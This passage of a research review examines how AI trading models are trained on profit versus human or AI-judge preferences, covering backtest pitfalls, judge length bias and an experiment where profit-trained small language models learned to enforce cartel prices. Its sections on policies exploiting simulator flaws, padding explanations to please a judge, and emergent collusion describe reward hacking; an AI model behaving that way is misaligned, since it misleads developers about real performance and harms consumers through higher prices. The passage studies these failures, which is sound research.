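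Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, combine profit and judgement differently. Their model chooses up to ten factors, measurable signals that may predict returns, and a fixed formula turns them into a portfolio. The reward is the portfolio's return above the index, reduced in proportion to a penalty of 0 to 10 that a language model gives for contradictions, invented content and similar faults. With a penalty of 3, a gain of 2 points becomes 1.4 and a loss of 2 points becomes −2.6. A fair gamble with flawless reasoning gets an average reward of zero, which avoids the side effect of the previous formula.

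Jiang and colleagues report annualised returns of 47.9% on large American companies and 40.6% on Chinese ones over 12 months. They say their method replaces "subjective human preferences" with financial results, but part of the reward is still an AI judge's opinion of the writing.

### Preferences in a simulated market

A program can also turn market results into preference labels. Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Trade with Preferences* for order execution, which involves buying or selling many shares without moving the price against the trader. Brokers usually follow fixed schedules, such as trading at a constant rate or in proportion to the market's volume, and switch between them by hand.

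Replaying old prices is a poor way to train for this task because recorded prices don't respond to new orders. The researchers instead used ABIDES-Gym, a simulator in which other programs trade in the same market. Some offer to buy and sell throughout the day, some follow trends and others trade at random. Each session simulated a trading day of six and a half hours.

The researchers trained four standard schedules separately, then combined them into a mixture that adapts to market conditions. They improved the mixture with a form of direct preference optimisation, using pairs of complete trading runs. They chose the preferred run in each pair by execution quality or speed, and they mention no human annotators.

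Suppose two runs each sell 100,000 shares. One gets an average of $49.98 and finishes at 3 p.m., while the other gets $49.95 and finishes at 11 a.m. A label that ranks one run above the other doesn't record the $3,000 difference in proceeds, so it contains less information than the prices and times themselves. Human labels could add information, because a broker might know when finishing early is worth $3,000 to a client. Xu and colleagues hope to capture preferences of this kind, but their experiment used only criteria that a program can compute.

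According to Xu and colleagues, the version trained for execution quality had the highest profits and lowest costs over 100 test runs, ahead of the fixed schedules and the original mixture. The version trained for speed finished sooner but made less profit. Both results held up under different simulated market conditions. This is good evidence that preference training can steer a trading policy towards a chosen goal, but it is not evidence about the reliability of human labels.

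### How simulated profit misleads

A trading policy optimised for simulated profit can exploit the simulation just as a chatbot exploits a reward model. The easiest flaw to exploit is a missing trading cost, which favours strategies that trade often. Similarly, if a replay lets a model buy any number of shares at the recorded price, the most profitable strategies may be those that trade far more shares than were on offer.

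A market of interacting programs avoids the second flaw but depends on how those programs behave. If the programs that offer to buy and sell never learn, a policy can exploit the same pattern indefinitely, whereas real traders would eventually raise their prices. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) addresses part of this problem with an environment where liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, depends on how the participants trade.

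The choice of companies can also inflate profits. Suppose an investor puts equal sums into ten companies, and eight rise by 20% while two go bankrupt. The investor loses 4%. Because of survivorship bias, a dataset that includes only companies still trading today would show a gain of 20%. *Trading-R1* used 12 very large companies and two index funds during a strong market, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the model toward buying.

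Another danger is backtest overfitting, in which a strategy fits the chance patterns of one historical period. A strategy with no skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over one year has a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 100 such strategies will therefore have a ratio of about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Reinforcement learning tries many strategies and strengthens whichever earned the most, so it is exposed to the same winner's curse as best-of-n.

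Sharpe ratios are noisier in short tests. Over three months, the standard deviation of the annualised ratio is about 2. Trading-R1's test covered June to August 2024, and its ratios on six stocks and funds ranged from 0.86 to 2.72. None of these would be surprising for a strategy without skill. All six are positive, which is a little more evidence of skill, but large American stocks tend to rise together, so the six results are not independent.

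The training data for Trading-R1 also ran from January 2024 to May 2025, with only the three test months left out. The model therefore learned from news published after the test period, which could reveal how the companies had fared. The comparison was only with other AI models, so it doesn't show whether the model did better than buying and holding the same stocks.

Such gaps are common. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies that tested AI trading systems by letting them make trades. Only 50 reported splitting their data properly by date, 47 including trading costs, and 48 guarding against survivorship bias. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

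Even when a test on past data is honest, its results may not hold under different market conditions. Trade-R1, for example, transferred poorly from Chinese to American stocks. Jiang and colleagues also cite two benchmarks, one using live fund investments and the other two decades of past prices, in which AI strategies fitted particular market phases and did worse when conditions changed.

### Profits from conduct nobody asked for

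An accurate profit figure can still reward the wrong behaviour, because it leaves out the harm to everyone else. Competing firms can all earn more by keeping prices high together. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to maximise profit, then tested whether they had learned to collude in this way. The models' main instructions were to seek profit, with no mention of collusion.

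High prices alone don't prove collusion, because two firms may also charge too much when neither understands the market. In a cartel, a firm that cuts its price to win customers can expect its rivals to punish it, which makes the cut unprofitable. To test for this punishment, Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that enforces the high price might also drop to 1.63 in the next period. In the original market, where no firm was forced to cut its price, the same rival stays at 1.81.

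They trained Qwen3-0.6B against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The figures below come from the first run of each kind:

| Rival during training | Profit, relative to normal competition | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | About the same | None | Unclear |
| A program that copies the model's last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
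| A program that often undercuts the model | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | No |

The second and third pairs charge almost the same price, about twice their costs, and earn almost the same profit, but only the third pair enforces that price. The second model had learned not to provoke a rival that retaliates, but it never learned to retaliate itself. The third had learned to match price cuts because doing so was profitable against a rival that kept undercutting. When it was paired with a copy of itself, this price matching made undercutting unprofitable, although no one had trained it to collude.

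Only four of the nine runs against the undercutting program produced this enforcement, and even then a cut of up to 5% was still profitable. A single very low price, which Tran and Yu call a price war, would have stopped the program from undercutting for ten periods. None of the models learned to use price wars, because they almost never tried them during training. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars during training, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations like those where they had been forced.

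They also ran a trading market, where two traders who know an asset's value can earn more if both place smaller orders. Competitive traders each order 0.71 units per unit of value, while members of a cartel would each order 0.53 and earn 12.5% more. After training against copies of themselves, some models ordered a quantity equal to the value in their instructions, or 1 unit per unit of value. In a market with twice the usual background trading, where the competitive and cartel orders both double, this happened to be close to the cartel's order of 1.06, and the models earned 15% more than competitive traders. But they ignored each other and would have ordered the same amount alone.

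These models are very small, the markets are simplified, and the cartel-like prices appeared only after training against particular scripted rivals, so the experiment can't show how often profit-trained agents would collude in real markets. But it does show that profit is a poor safeguard, since a developer who looked only at profits would have rated the second and third models as successes. Human labels might not help either, because the two price histories are almost identical, and an annotator could tell the pairs apart only by seeing what happened after a forced price cut.

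### Judging reasons before the returns arrive

If profit is noisy and slow, a developer might prefer to score the argument for a trade on the day the model makes it. *Trade-R1* and *Alpha-R1* already do this in part with AI judges. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested how reliable such judges are.

Four AI models from different companies made 1,000 investment decisions. For each decision, they saw an hour of prices, the current portfolio and limits such as how much they could hold, and they explained their choice. Three AI judges scored every explanation on a five-point scale without knowing how the trade would turn out. The judges agreed well on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.72. But they barely agreed (kappa 0.20) on whether an explanation took proper account of the portfolio's limits, which is one of the things an investor would most want checked.

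The ranking of the models also depended on the judge. Chang and colleagues found that one model came first reliably enough to report, with reservations, but they couldn't separate the models below it. A single judge would have produced a clear ranking, but that ranking would have depended on which company made the judge.

They also planted 50 short but correct explanations, each with at most 60 tokens and at least three relevant facts. These scored 2.81 points lower than the ordinary ones, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 4. If the short explanations contained everything a reader needed, this is a severe bias towards length. But some of the penalty may be fair, because 60 tokens leave little room to discuss risk or the portfolio's limits.

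A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward more by writing longer explanations than by choosing better trades. This may be less of a problem in *Alpha-R1*, where the judge checks mainly for contradictions and invented content, which short explanations can avoid as well as long ones.

Chang and colleagues don't regard human experts as a solution, because experts also have to judge before the result is known and may also disagree or favour polished writing. That is a fair reason to test expert labels as carefully as AI ones, but the experiment included neither human judges nor investment returns. It therefore can't show whether experts would have shared the bias towards length, or whether the highest-scoring explanations led to better investments.

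### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains one copy of a model on investors' judgements and another on the profit from the same decisions. Bridgewater's investors labelled documents rather than trades. *FinDPO* (2025) aims to improve automated trading by aligning a model with human preferences about financial sentiment, but judging whether a news story sounds positive is different from judging whether to buy the stock. *Learning to Trade Like an Expert* trains models on multiple-choice questions drawn from textbooks and past markets, with answers checked by a committee of AI models instead of a panel of investors, and then tests whether that knowledge carries over to trading.

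A direct comparison would be possible with methods that already exist:

1. Each morning, a model reads the day's news and writes two different proposals for the same sum of money.
2. Before the market opens, several investors independently choose the better proposal. Some pairs return weeks later, with the names and dates disguised, to measure self-consistency.
3. Ten trading days later, a program records which proposal earned more after costs, compared with the index and adjusted for risk.
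4. The researchers train one copy of the model on the investors' choices, one on the market's, one on both, and one on randomly shuffled labels.
5. They test all four on later months and in another country's market, at several strengths of optimisation.

Collecting the investors' choices before the results exist prevents hindsight from influencing them. Every condition uses pairs, so any difference comes from the source of the labels rather than their format. The shuffled labels serve as a control, as in Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Varying the strength of optimisation matters because the source that works best under mild training might fail first under strong training.

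The main difficulty is the amount of test data needed. Suppose the copy trained on profit picks the better-performing stock 51.6% of the time and the copy trained on investors' choices 53.2%, which correspond to correlations of 0.05 and 0.1 with actual returns. Each model would need about 7,800 independent test pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors. Thirty-two pairs a day would supply that many in a year, but stocks move together and ten-day periods overlap, so the number needed would be several times higher.

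A fair comparison also has to account for cost. If an investor takes ten minutes per pair at $150 an hour, 10,000 labels cost $250,000, while labels based on market profit cost almost nothing once the proposals exist. The researchers should therefore compare the two sources both with equal numbers of labels and with equal budgets, since investor labels could do better in the first comparison but worse in the second.

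The most useful pairs would be those where nearly all the investors chose the proposal that earned less. Most of these results would be bad luck, and similar proposals should do better in later months. If similar proposals kept earning less, the investors would share a mistaken belief that their agreement could not have revealed. If the kinds of proposals that had earned more stopped being profitable once conditions changed, the profit labels would be at fault, because they had favored whatever happened to suit the training period.
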